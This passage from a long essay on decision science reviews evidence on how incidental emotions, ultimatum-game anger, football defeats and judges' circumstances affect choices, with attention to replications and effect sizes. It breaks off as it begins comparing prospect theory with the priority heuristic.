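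Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, objected that this lumps all unpleasant emotions together, although few people would expect a frightened leader and an angry one to make the same decisions. They proposed appraisal-tendency theory instead. An appraisal is a judgement about a situation that goes with an emotion, such as that somebody is to blame. In earlier research, people had recalled emotional events and rated them on six dimensions. The ratings for anger and fear were as follows.

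| Dimension | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (how predictable events seem) | High | Low |
| Control (how far people, and not circumstances, seem to bring events about) | High | Low |
| Responsibility (how far someone or something else seems responsible) | High | Medium |
| Effort the person expects to make | Medium | High |
| Pleasantness | Low | Low |
| Attention | Medium | Medium |

The theory derives its prediction about risk in four steps:

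1. People feel fear when they are unsure what will happen and think it is out of their hands. They feel anger when they are sure what happened and think a person did it.
2. Each emotion leaves them inclined to appraise later events in the same way, even events that have nothing to do with its cause.
3. People judge a hazard to be more dangerous when it seems uncertain and beyond anyone's control.
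4. So frightened people should see more risk than usual and avoid it, while angry people should see less and take more.

If all bad moods made people pessimistic, anger and fear would push judgements in the same direction, so an experimenter can test that theory against this one by comparing the two emotions. This theory is also more compatible with intentional models than it first appears. An angry gambler who bets because she feels sure of winning has an ordinary reason for betting, but her beliefs and goals can't explain why she became surer of winning after someone took her parking space.

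Lerner and Keltner first tested the theory on 97 students by measuring temperament, not passing emotions. The students reported how readily they became afraid or angry, then estimated the annual deaths from twelve causes, knowing that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. The more fearful students gave higher estimates, and the angrier students gave lower ones. This pattern appeared in an analysis that held one emotion constant while examining the other, because students prone to one also tended to be prone to the other.

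The two psychologists followed this with *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), which reported four more studies. Three again measured temperament. The fourth made people afraid or angry, as a test of carryover requires. Fear went with pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, and anger with optimistic estimates and risky choices, whether the emotion was natural or induced. Angry people's expectations were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people.

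The paper's statistics were weaker than its thousands of citations might suggest. Lu, Efendić and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025), pointed out that the study of risky choices had only 75 students, and that some results counted as support only because the tests looked for an effect in one direction. They repeated the three temperament studies online with 780 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. Participants compared their own chances of experiencing 23 events with other people's, and chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a pandemic. Chambers (2024), who oversaw the review, titled his verdict *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. The results supported the theory for people's general optimism and for events whose outcome was ambiguous, but did not support it for unpleasant events or the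 choice between programmes.

Even the successes would be of limited use to a forecaster. People prone to anger were slightly less optimistic than others (a correlation of −0.15). Anger went with optimism only after the analysis adjusted for angry people's tendency to be fearful and unhappy too. The researchers also tested hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, goes with uncertainty and little control. According to the theory, hopeful people should have been pessimistic about ambiguous events, but they were markedly optimistic, as the simple view of good and bad moods implies.

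The replication left out the one study that induced emotions, so it didn't directly test carryover. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites a later experiment in which researchers made some people angry and others afraid, and the angry group took more risks in a gambling task. Comparing those two groups can't show whether anger made people bolder or fear made them more careful.

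### Prices after a sad or disgusting film

In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) extended the theory from estimates to prices. They recruited 199 people, mostly students, for what looked like two unrelated studies, and divided them among six groups of about 33. In the first study, everyone watched a film clip of about four minutes, which showed either the death of a boy's mentor (from *The Champ*), a man using a filthy toilet (from *Trainspotting*), or fish at the Great Barrier Reef. People who saw the sad or disgusting clip then wrote about how they would feel in that situation, while the rest wrote about their daily activities.

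In the second study, half the participants received a set of highlighter pens at the start. They then chose, on each of 28 lines, between keeping the set and trading it for cash, from 50 cents up to $14. The point at which they switched gave their selling price. The others saw the pens without owning them and chose, on each line, between getting the pens and getting the cash. Their switching point gave a "choice price", which resembles a buying price except that nobody has to hand over money. The experimenters later carried out one of each person's choices, picked at random, so participants had an incentive to answer truthfully.

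After the fish clip, owners wanted an average of $4.80 for their pens and non-owners valued them at $3.70, a gap like the one between mug owners and buyers in the previous section. The experimenters had predicted how each emotion would change these prices. Disgust should make people want to get rid of what they have and take in nothing new, which would lower both prices. Sadness should make people want to change their circumstances, which owners can do by selling and non-owners by acquiring something. Sad owners should therefore accept less for the pens, and sad non-owners should value them more.

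All four predictions came true. Disgust removed the price gap between owners and non-owners, and sadness reversed it, so that people who didn't have the pens valued them more than people who did. If sadness had lowered the value of everything, choice prices would not have risen. The goals also came from a theory the experimenters had stated beforehand, unlike the desires one could invent for Dennett's lectern.

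No participant guessed that the experimenters were testing whether feelings from the film affected the prices. This doesn't show that people misreported their reasons, because nobody asked them why they chose those prices.

Some of the evidence was weak. The rise in choice prices after the sad film only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and even the ordinary gap between owners and non-owners reached it only on a one-sided test. The writing task also made sad and disgusted participants think about their own feelings in an imagined situation. A later study again found that sadness raised the price people would pay, and it linked the effect to their focus on themselves. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have come from the writing, although a second study of selling prices gave the same results.

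Garg, Williams and Lerner, in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (2018), tested choice prices again with 111 students, using a clip from *Steel Magnolias* and an insulated water bottle. Sad participants valued the bottle at $6.42 on average and the others at $5.35. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual prices typically vary), compared with 0.49 in the original study. Combining the two studies gave an estimate of 0.43, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.77, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large.

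Garg and colleagues also offered half the students popcorn and a drink, expecting a treat to weaken the effect. Instead, the difference between sad and neutral students was larger among those offered popcorn ($1.56) than among the rest (61 cents), though this could easily be chance. The replication shared an author with the original. Nobody in it sold anything, so it did not test the selling half of the 2004 finding about sadness.

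The effect of disgust has held up less well. Researchers who revisited *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* found that disgust had no effect on prices. Yet disgust apparently did produce the expected goal, since people who felt more disgusted reported a much stronger wish to expel or avoid things (a correlation of 0.79). They also reported a stronger wish to change their circumstances, the goal that was supposed to distinguish sadness, and that correlation was about as high for disgust (0.51) as for sadness (0.48). So knowing how disgusted a person was, and what the disgust made her want, would not have helped predict her price.

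### Pooling the experiments

A 2020 meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues averaged the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between fear and avoiding risk, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between people. But it combined experiments that induced fear with studies of naturally fearful people and of patients. An anxious patient may have avoided risks for years, for reasons other than a passing fear, so 0.22 can't serve as an estimate of carryover.

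A 2022 review of 28 experiments on induced emotions moderately supported appraisal-tendency theory. Results differed by emotion, partly as the theory predicts. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) covered only decisions about money and pooled 114 effects from 26 articles. Fear made people slightly more cautious, as the theory predicts. Anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average, so the theory's prediction about anger was not supported.

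An average of zero can hide real effects that differ from study to study, which statisticians call heterogeneity. If anger makes people bolder in one kind of task and more cautious in another, the average could be zero even though anger matters in both. Studies of emotion and risk disagree a great deal. Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024) note that in some of them good moods encourage risk-taking and bad moods discourage it, while others find the opposite. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced five emotions or a neutral state in 307 students and found that emotion in general raised self-reported inclination to take risks, with the neutral students scoring lowest. Results are also inconsistent for behaviour such as helping, and *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis, takes that inconsistency as its starting point.

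Publication bias can also make averages too high. Suppose a hundred laboratories each test an emotion that has no effect, comparing two groups of 33. About five will find a significant difference by chance, and with groups this small, a difference must be about half a standard deviation to be significant. If journals publish the chance findings that fit a theory and the other laboratories don't submit theirs, a reviewer who averages the published studies will find a substantial effect where there is none. Publication bias would exaggerate a small real effect in the same way. The 2004 result for sadness and choice prices was 0.49 standard deviations with about 33 people in each group, which is almost exactly the smallest difference that would have been significant.

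Solving this problem takes a large study whose researchers commit to an analysis in advance, so that a null result is as informative as a positive one. Combining more small studies doesn't solve it, because the missing studies are still left out.

### A frightening film and the evening news

Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, asked whether emotion is what changes people's choices in carryover experiments. They divided 186 students at the University of Nottingham into three groups. One group watched footage of the Great Barrier Reef, another watched a tense scene from *The Shining*, and the third watched 1990s news reports about BSE, the cattle disease that people could catch from infected beef. They used the news reports because real events tend to stir up several emotions at once.

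The students then put a cash value on two lotteries, each paying £12 or nothing. For one, they saw the experimenter put ten red and ten blue discs into a bag, so they knew the odds were even. For the other, they knew the bag held both colours but not how many of each.

*The Shining* raised people's reported fear by about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8 but didn't significantly change the value they put on either lottery. The BSE reports raised fear by only 1 point, and also raised disgust, but had more influence. They lowered the average value by 59p when the odds were unknown and by 48p when they were known, though the 48p drop could be chance.

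When men and women are considered separately, the BSE reports cut men's valuations by 91p and £1.18, while women's barely moved. Men who had watched the fish valued the lottery with known odds about 90p higher than women did, a gap that economists often find, and the news reports removed it. The experiment had only 86 men in three groups, so this result needs confirming.

Masters and colleagues then checked whether the students whose emotions had changed most were the ones whose valuations had changed. Among men who had seen *The Shining*, an increase in fear was unrelated to what they would accept for either lottery. Losing pleasant, low-energy feelings such as calm did predict a lower valuation. This loss accounted for 96 per cent of the film's effect on men's valuations when the odds were known, but that effect was itself too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers considered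 this part of their analysis exploratory. For the BSE reports, they found no reliable link between valuations and any emotion.

Most earlier experimenters had not made this check. They showed one group a frightening film, found that the group reported more fear and took fewer risks, and concluded that fear reduces risk-taking. In Nottingham the same reasoning would have attributed to fear an effect it apparently didn't cause. Other effects of the film could be responsible, since it also makes people less calm, gives them something to think about and may suggest that the world is dangerous. A forecaster could use the fact that the film lowered men's valuations without knowing why it did, but anyone trying to explain the men's choices would have to admit that the cause is unknown.

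### Seven thousand viewers

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) is by far the most powerful test yet. The researchers recruited 7,000 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and published a detailed analysis plan beforehand. Five groups watched films meant to produce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust. Each group had two different clips, so the result didn't depend on one scene. All five then made risky choices with real money at stake, as did a control group that saw no film. Another group only watched the clips and rated how they felt.

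The films strongly changed the emotions they were meant to change, but the groups that saw cheerful or calming films took about as much risk as those that saw unpleasant ones. None of the groups differed significantly in risk-taking from people who had seen no film.

A larger study can detect smaller effects. With 33 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about half a standard deviation. If the researchers split their 7,000 participants evenly among the seven conditions, each condition had 1,000 people and the margin was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect as large as the one Lerner, Small and Loewenstein reported for sadness and prices would have been very hard to miss.

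The result contradicts more than one earlier claim. According to appraisal-tendency theory, fear and anxiety should have made people more cautious, and the 2023 meta-analysis had found that fear did so slightly. If Matsumoto and Wilson were right that any emotion makes people more willing to take risks, all the strongly emotional groups should have differed from the control group. The study is weaker evidence against the theory's claim about anger, because the film clips that produced anger also produced sadness and disgust, and the theory doesn't predict the same effect for those emotions.

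### Could the experiment have missed a real effect?

The group that rated the films felt a good deal, which suggests that people can be moved by such clips even if they watch them at home, perhaps with the television on. Having a separate group do the ratings was sensible, because naming a feeling can weaken its influence on what a person does next, but it meant that the researchers couldn't check, as Masters and colleagues did, whether the most frightened individuals were the most cautious. A believer in carryover could still argue that a film's effect may fade within minutes, or that no clip may come close to the anger people feel after a row at home or when their football team loses. That would be a new and narrower theory, because the original experiments used the same kind of clips, lasting about four minutes, and were presented as evidence about everyday economic life.

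The stakes may have been too small for people to care, but they were also small in the earlier experiments, where people chose between highlighters and at most $14. A critic who rejects this result for that reason would have to reject the earlier ones too. Larger stakes might even weaken carryover. Lerner and Keltner cite experiments in which people who expected to justify their decisions paid closer attention to what was relevant, and anger from an unrelated source then affected their judgements less. People with a lot of money at risk may be similarly careful.

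A better reply is that choices between lotteries are too abstract. In the theory, emotion affects choice first by changing how certain and controllable things seem, and stated odds leave a frightened person little room for pessimism. The other evidence fits this reply fairly well. In Nottingham the news reports had a clearer effect when nobody knew what was in the bag, and Lu and colleagues found support for the theory in people's expectations about ambiguous events but not in their choice between two programmes with stated odds. Neither result is strong, since one depends on a small sample and the other on temperament rather than a passing emotion. A study as large as the one in 2026, but with unknown odds, would settle the matter.

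If the reply is right, it supports the intentional model, because emotions would then change choices mainly by changing beliefs about uncertain things. Someone who asked people what they expected, between the film and the choice, could predict what they would do without knowing how they felt.

The 2026 study also covers only risk, so it can't show that sadness has no effect on prices. Some other outcomes have had large tests too. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020), Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three published experiments with 1,239 people. They used three ways of inducing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour, and found no effect in any of the experiments.

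An effect of anger on punishment looks more promising, perhaps because anger is about blame to begin with. In one study that Lerner and Keltner describe, people angered by a crime judged defendants in unrelated cases more harshly, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. If he had been punished, they might still be angry, but their anger no longer affected the other cases. The participants firmly believed that his fate had not influenced them. A model of what they thought about each defendant would therefore have left out the cause of their harsher judgments. But this was a single study from a period when small samples were normal, and no one has yet tested its result on the scale of the test for risk.

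### How much of the 2015 claim is left

In their 2015 review, Lerner and colleagues called emotions "potent, pervasive, predictable" drivers of decisions. They meant integral emotions as well as incidental ones, and these experiments give no reason to doubt that a swimmer's fear of the high board affects whether she jumps. Lerner and colleagues also proposed a model of choice that added emotions to the beliefs and preferences of rational choice theory. Such a model could keep integral emotions even if incidental ones turned out to have very little effect.

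It is no longer defensible to call incidental emotions "potent" where the choice is between gambles with real money. "Pervasive" doesn't fit either, because disgust had no effect on prices in one replication or on unethical behaviour in another. "Predictable" matters most to a forecaster, but when experiments do find an effect, it appears in different groups or conditions, such as in men but not women, or for unknown odds but not known ones. If researchers can locate an effect only after looking at the data, it doesn't help them predict the next case.

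The best supported of the specific predictions is that sad people will pay more for something they don't yet own. At least three studies have found this effect, though it is probably smaller than the 2004 and 2018 estimates suggest. Someone predicting what the woman on her way home from the cinema would pay for her pens might add a few cents because of the film, but finding out whether she needs pens would improve the prediction more.

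## 2003 to 2026: anger and disappointment in bargaining, courtrooms and homes

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money with another (the responder). If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. But *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003) reports that the most common offer is about half, and that responders refuse offers of around 20 per cent about half the time.

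Players often report that a low offer made them angry. This anger is an integral emotion because the offer itself causes it, unlike sadness left over from a film. But an angry responder also has an obvious reason to refuse. If the proposer has offered $2 out of $10, refusing costs her $2 and the proposer $8. A responder who refuses may have lost her temper, or may have calmly given up $2 for something she wanted more, such as punishing the proposer.

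### A price for coming off worse

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt developed the second explanation in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assumed that people want money but dislike unequal outcomes, a preference they called inequity aversion. For a responder who would get less than the proposer, the utility of a split is:

U = own money − α × (proposer's money − own money)

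The number α measures how much she minds being behind. (The full formula also subtracts something when she is ahead, but that doesn't matter for low offers.) Accepting $2 out of $10 leaves her $6 behind, so it is worth 2 − 6α. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0. She should therefore refuse when 2 − 6α is below 0, which happens when α is greater than 1/3.

This is still an intentional model, with one more desire than the selfish version, and its predictions can be wrong. By the same arithmetic, she should refuse $1 if α is above 1/8 and $3 if it is above 3/4. If she refuses $3 on Monday, her α must be above 3/4, so she should also refuse $2 on Tuesday. In this model, she need not feel anything when she refuses.

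If people have a general preference for fairness, those who refuse unfair offers should also treat others fairly. But Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, found that people who refused unfair offers were no more generous or cooperative than others in other games. They suggested that people refuse in order to avoid accepting an inferior position. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is consistent with this result, because someone can mind being behind without much minding being ahead. However, the result suggests that "a sense of fairness" is a poor name for α, which measures how much someone minds being behind.

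### Offers from people and from computers

Sanfey's team scanned the brains of 19 people while they played as responders, with $10 to be split in each round. Each player received ten offers that supposedly came from ten people they had just met, and the same ten offers from a computer. The experimenters had fixed all the offers in advance. Players refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60 per cent of the $1 offers from people, but significantly fewer of the same offers from the computer.

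Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a part of the brain that earlier studies had linked to anger and disgust. Players with more activity there refused more unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.45 on the right side. That estimate is rough because there were only 19 players. The region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so the scans can't show that the players were angry.

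Inequity aversion can explain the computer result, because a computer has no use for $8 and a player who accepts its $2 isn't behind anyone. Sally Blount's 1995 experiment is harder to explain this way. *Frustration and Anger in the Ultimatum Game* (Aina, Battigalli and Gamba, 2020) reports that Blount found fewer refusals when a random procedure had divided the money between two people than when a person had, even though the other player would have ended up ahead in either case. Responders apparently cared about how someone had treated them as well as the amounts.

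### Messages and delays

If people refuse low offers partly to tell the proposer off, they should refuse less often when they have a cheaper way to do it. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, tested this with 148 pairs of students splitting $20. In 86 of the pairs, the responder could send a written message with the decision. The message couldn't influence the offer, which the proposer had already made, and the two never played again.

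Without messages, responders refused 12 of the 20 offers of $4 or less, compared with 6 of 19 with messages. Most of those who received such offers wrote something negative, and one student who accepted $4 added, "You are lucky I'm broke!" The difference in refusals is large, but it comes from 39 people and was significant only on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

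Delay seems to have a similar effect. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play for €10. All of them filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes, half of the responders before deciding whether to accept their offer and half afterwards. Responders who decided at once accepted 16 per cent of €2 offers and no €1 offers, while those who had to wait accepted 75 per cent of €2 offers and 66 per cent of €1 offers.

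These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received such low offers. The group that didn't wait also accepted unusually few of them, whereas responders elsewhere accept about half. Everyone knew the order of events from the start, so responders who were going to wait may have expected lower offers.

A much larger experiment had mixed results. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people online and let proposers offer either 5 or 2 out of 10. Responders decided at once, then learned that they could reconsider after 24 hours. When paid in cash, they refused 43 per cent of the low offers at first and 39 per cent a day later. Nine people switched from refusing to accepting, but six switched the other way. When the payment was in tickets for a lottery with €500 prizes, refusals fell from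 28 to 21 per cent. Eleven people switched to accepting and three to refusing, a difference that is again significant only on a one-sided test.

People may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of the effect of waiting. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which people who instead had to decide quickly accepted fewer unfair offers. A pause probably reduces refusals, but by much less than the Maastricht figures suggest.

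Even a modest effect of this kind is a problem for a fixed taste for fairness, because messages and delays do not change anyone's money and so should not affect the choice. To explain the Maastricht result, α would have to fall from above 1/3 to below it while students answered questions such as what their favourite colour was. A richer intentional model can explain the effect of messages by adding a desire to tell the proposer what one thinks of the offer, which a responder can satisfy by message without giving up money. Anger explains the effect of delay better, because anger fades. But a responder may also use the time to think, and of the eleven lottery players who switched to accepting, nine said something like "two lottery tickets are better than none."

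### Refusing when it punishes nobody

Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, changed the rules so that a refusal no longer cost the proposer anything. In this "impunity game", accepting $2 is still worth 2 − 6α to an inequity-averse responder, but refusing leaves her with nothing and the proposer with $8, which is worth −8α to her. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, so she should never refuse, however much she dislikes inequality.

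Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. The rate was similar in a private version, in which the proposer never learned of the refusal. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed these refusals to emotions that commit people to resisting unfairness whatever the consequences.

A critic could reply that the responders were trying to impress the experimenter. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) tested this in China in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*. Each student took an envelope into a cubicle and either kept the 2 yuan inside or left it there, believing that someone else would keep 8 yuan regardless. Some students were alone, while an experimenter watched the others. The table gives the percentage who left the money.

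| | Proposer would learn of the refusal | Proposer would not |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59% | 58% |
| Student alone | 53% | 31% |

Having any audience roughly doubled the refusals, so a wish to look principled explains many of them. Still, 31 per cent gave up money even when nobody would ever know. Ma and colleagues attributed these private refusals to negative emotion, but they inferred this by ruling out other motives and didn't measure what anyone felt.

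Their own questionnaire casts some doubt on it. When students in the fully private condition considered a range of imaginary offers, 36 per cent said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, but 26 per cent said they would refuse 9. Anger at unfair treatment can't explain why someone would turn down nearly all the money. Some of these students may have felt uncomfortable about taking so much, and others may have misunderstood the question or not taken it seriously. Some of the students who refused 2 yuan may have done so for the same reasons.

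The power to punish also matters. Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, found that people refused unfair offers more often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, although they rated offers as less fair in the impunity game. If feeling unfairly treated were enough to make people refuse, they should have refused more often in the impunity game. Many responders seem to refuse only when refusing achieves something, as an intentional model would predict.

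### Predicting a refusal before it happens

"She refused because she was angry" explains nothing in advance unless someone can tell beforehand who will be angry, and how angry they will have to be to give up the money. Aina and colleagues tested a theory that tries to do this. It treats anger as a result of frustration, which it measures as the gap between what a person expected to get and the most she can now get. In the theory's simplest form, an angry responder values a split as:

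U = own money − θ × frustration × proposer's money

Here θ is her sensitivity to anger. Suppose she is offered $2 out of $10. If she expected $4.50, her frustration is 2.5, and accepting is worth 2 − 20θ, so she refuses if θ is above 0.1. If she expected $3, her frustration is 1, and she refuses only if θ is above 0.25. Two equally irritable people may therefore respond differently to the same offer because one expected more. Unlike inequity aversion, this theory requires a forecaster to know what the responder expected.

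In the experiment, responders estimated how likely a fair split was, and proposers then chose between a fair split and a greedy one. Responders who refused a greedy offer had put the chance of a fair one at 62 per cent on average, compared with 42 per cent for those who accepted. So expectations helped to predict refusals. But when Aina and colleagues raised the amount that responders would have received from the fair split, which should have made a greedy offer more frustrating, refusals didn't increase.

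Other responders had to commit to an answer before knowing what the proposer had done. The acceptance rate for a greedy offer was 76 per cent in this group and 54 per cent among responders who had received one. The rules and the money were the same, so the difference, which resembles the hot-cold empathy gap, is some of the better evidence that an immediate emotion matters. However, in this group too, more optimistic responders were more likely to refuse, although nobody could yet have been frustrated. People who expect fairness may simply be less willing to accept a greedy offer.

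The emotion may not be mainly anger. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022), in *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*, thought that asking people how angry they were might suggest that they ought to be angry. Before responding to splits of $1, 715 players instead marked on a grid how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Participants had also placed twenty words, such as "angry" and "sad", on the same grid, and a neural network used these placements to estimate which word best fitted each feeling.

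Feelings before a refusal were most likely to match sadness (13.5 per cent), disappointment (12.8) and disgust (12.5), while anger came fifth at 10.3 per cent. Anger ranked first only for the lowest offer, 5 cents. These percentages are close, and the network identified the right word only 36 per cent of the time when tested (guessing would give 5 per cent). When the researchers used each player's own placement of the words, disgust came first and anger was almost level with disappointment. The study doesn't show that anger is unimportant, but its results make it risky to infer anger from a refusal. Disappointment also fits the theory Aina and colleagues tested, in which frustration means getting less than one expected.

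### When the home team loses unexpectedly

In the ultimatum game, people direct their anger at the person who caused it. Anger that harms someone uninvolved would be a stronger challenge to intentional models. In the largest laboratory test, short films had little effect on unrelated choices, but a football defeat can upset people far more than a film clip.

In *Family Violence and Football* (2011), the economists David Card and Gordon Dahl compared police reports with the results of six American professional teams between 1995 and 2006. Bad teams lose more often and their cities may differ in other ways, which could distort a simple comparison of wins and losses. Card and Dahl therefore used the bookmakers' point spread, the margin by which the favourite is expected to win. The spread reflects form, injuries and whatever else people know before the game. Among games with the same spread,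 the result is close to chance, so if violence is higher after defeats, the defeats are probably the cause.

When a team lost after being the favourite by four points or more, reports of men attacking their wives or girlfriends at home rose by about 10 per cent. The increase was concentrated around the end of the game. Defeats in games expected to be close made little difference, and unexpected victories didn't reduce violence. As in the experiment by Aina and colleagues, expectations seem to matter. A man's belief that his team would win helps to explain his disappointment, but it gives him no reason to hit his partner.

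Aina and colleagues also cite research by Ignacio Munyo and Martín Rossi that links unexpected defeats to violent crime. But in *Football, alcohol, and domestic abuse* (2024), Ria Ivandić, Tom Kirchmaier and colleagues studied eight years of police calls in Greater Manchester, England, and found that unexpected results made no significant difference to domestic abuse. Abuse fell by about 5 per cent during matches, then rose and peaked about ten hours later. The rise came entirely from perpetrators who had been drinking. Drinking may also explain part of the American result. The point spread accounts for how much people were likely to drink before a game, but not for how much more they drank because their team had lost.

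### Judges after a defeat, before lunch and in the heat

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, applies the same method to judges, comparing juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. Sentences averaged about 17 months, and were about 35 days, or roughly 7 per cent, longer in the week after an unexpected defeat. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did defeats in close contests. The increase came from judges who had studied at the university and fell mainly on black defendants.

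The difference between graduates and other judges is hard to explain unless the judges cared about the team, which makes an emotional cause more plausible. Judges are unlikely to give this explanation themselves, because a football result can't justify a sentence. Although the study covers thousands of cases, its result depends on a small number of weekends, because a college team plays only about a dozen games a season and seldom loses when it is the clear favourite. The result would be more convincing if other studies found it with different teams and courts.

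The most famous study of judges provides much weaker evidence. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. The researchers had not measured hunger or mood and couldn't separate the effect of food from that of rest, but many people concluded that hungry judges are harsh.

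Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases wasn't random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners won about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after allowing for legal representation.

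Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. His simulations showed that this could produce a substantial part of the drop in favourable rulings. If he is right, the judges' goal of finishing on time and their beliefs about which cases would take longest explain much of what people had attributed to hunger.

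The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens calculated in 2017 that it was about two standard deviations, four times the estimated effect of a sad film on the price of highlighter pens. He argued that if hunger affected people this much, everyday life would be severely disrupted shortly before lunch. In a 2023 study of about half a million cases in India and Pakistan, however, Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily Ramadan fast was longer. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and charity, so this doesn't show that hunger caused the leniency, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that hunger makes judges harsh.

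The claim that hot weather affects judges' decisions has held up less well. In *Temperature and Decisions* (2019), Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian examined 207,000 decisions by American immigration judges from 2000 to 2004. They reported that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55 per cent, or about one percentage point from a rate of about 16 per cent, even though the judges worked indoors. In 2022 the legal scholar Holger Spamann showed that the result depended on errors in the data and code and on the choice of sample. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the data to cover 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed sign, and the data ruled out an effect as large as the original.

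### From a rate to a person

Suppose the police in a city with 100,000 couples normally receive ten reports of domestic violence on a Sunday. If Card and Dahl are right, they will receive about eleven after an unexpected football defeat. A police chief could use this to decide how many officers to schedule. But the risk for an average couple rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. Someone worried about a particular man would learn far more from whether he had been violent before than from the football results.

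Similarly, an extra 35 days matters a great deal to the boy who serves them, and a court system that adds them because of football is unjust. A lawyer would still predict his sentence better from the charge and his record than from football.

When people choose between two options, a change in the rate of choosing one alters the best guess about an individual only if it crosses 50 per cent. In the lottery version of the game that Oechssler and colleagues ran, refusals fell from 28 to 21 per cent overnight, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about the players should have predicted that each would accept, both before and after the delay. In Xiao and Houser's study, refusals fell from 60 to 32 per cent, which changes the best guess from refusing to accepting, though it would still be wrong for about a third of the players.

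The original hungry-judge result would have been even more useful, because if judges really went from granting 65 per cent of requests to almost none, an observer could predict many individual rulings from the time of day alone. But the order of the cases is a good alternative explanation for that result.

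## 2006 to 2026: contests to predict choices

A football result or a ten-minute delay may change how often people do something, but a forecaster first needs an estimate of what they would otherwise do. Psychologists and economists have compared ways of making that estimate by testing rival models on the same set of choices, none of which had been used to fit the models. They have mostly used gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, so it is clear what someone would choose if she believed those figures and wanted the highest average payoff. The models that predict best often include a calculation of average payoff, but they add other processes that look much less like reasoning from beliefs and goals.

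### Weighing everything or stopping early

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, argued that expected utility theory describes people's choices badly, partly because people give too much weight to outcomes they consider certain. The two Israeli psychologists kept the theory's method of multiplying and adding but changed what goes into it:

V = Σ π(p) × v(x)

Here v(x) is the value of a gain or loss x, and π(p) is the weight a person gives to its probability p. As Tversky and Kahneman (1992) explain, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. People also give small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. These weights aren't beliefs, since someone can know that a chance is 80 per cent and still treat it as if it were 60.

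The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubted that people weigh and add at all. In the 1990s he and his colleagues studied heuristics that consider reasons one at a time and decide on the first one that separates the options. They found that such rules could answer factual questions as accurately as methods that combine all the information, and sometimes more accurately. In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, extended the idea to gambles. For gambles with two possible outcomes and no losses, their rule has three steps:

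1. Compare the smallest amounts each gamble could pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest amount on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. If not, compare the probabilities of getting those minimum amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. If not, choose the gamble with the highest possible payoff.

One of Kahneman and Tversky's problems offered a choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing.

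| Method | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
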